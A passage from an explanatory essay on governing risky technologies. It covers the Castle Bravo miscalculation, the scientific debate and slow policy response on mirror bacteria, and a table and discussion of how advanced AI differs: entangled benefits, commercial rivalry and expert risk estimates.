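Evidence is more useful if a catastrophe would not have erased it, as with the Oak Ridge measurements or the record of smaller mistakes. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react in the explosion. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The same laboratory had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere,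 and we know about its error with Castle Bravo only because people survived it.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions of these molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists (the number given in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned against creating one. Some of them had once hoped to make mirror bacteria.

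They feared that immune systems might not fight off a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, crops and wild animals, and nobody could recall it. But David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work.

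The benefits of mirror bacteria look modest. Mirror versions of some drugs may last longer in the body, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how the bacteria could produce them in bulk. But chemists can already make some mirror molecules without bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that studies mirror proteins, says the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the bacteria are the reverse. People can therefore give up the bacteria and keep most of the benefit. This is close to the kind of case in which Gardiner thinks it reasonable to focus on the worst outcome.

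Even so, governments have decided very little. In July 2026, a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long pieces of mirror DNA were still proposals. The US National Academies have published workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology*. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still described policy discussions as emerging. For now, the main safeguard is that scientists have chosen not to try. No group is known to be building a mirror organism, though the United States awarded nearly $4 million for such work in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

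This restraint has not really been tested, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Experts think it may take another 10 to 30 years. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the necessary abilities are growing and that laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

Scientists also disagree about where to stop. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It could make drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Oehm wants the limit set well short of the danger, so that crossing it slightly does not put the world at risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is funding studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which scientists can do without making anything close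 to a mirror bacterium.

### How AI differs

| Case | Main benefit | Could people undo the worst mistake? | Who could go ahead | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Military advantage | No | Very few governments | Little |
| Genetic engineering | Research, later medicines | Perhaps not | Many laboratories | Little at first |
| Colliders | Knowledge | No | A few laboratories | Little |
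| Mirror life | Cheaper mirror drugs | Probably not | Nobody yet, perhaps many later | Little so far |
| Advanced AI | Cures and faster growth, possibly on a vast scale | Depends on the step | Several companies and governments | Very strong |

With AI, people can't separate the benefits from the danger as neatly as Oehm separates mirror molecules from mirror bacteria. Asilomar's weakened bacteria were almost as useful for research as ordinary ones, but weakening an AI model to the same degree would remove much of what customers pay for. AI companies also raise their own money, so no public funder has as much control over them as the NIH had over biologists.

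The rivalry over AI most resembles the one over the atomic bomb. Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on partly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But Nautilus explains that Germany never pursued a bomb with much conviction, because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. A government or company that justifies a risk by pointing to a rival should find out how fast the rival is actually moving.

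The largest difference is in the estimated risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent is about 17,000 times the limit in Buck's story. The physicists went ahead because they thought the disaster was impossible, whereas many people who build AI think it could cause one.

When physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, doubt about the calculation raises the risk, because the true figure could be much higher but can hardly be much lower. An estimate of 5 percent could be far too high or far too low. Physicists could also find out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere by measuring how nitrogen nuclei react, but nobody yet knows what measurement would settle the question about AI.
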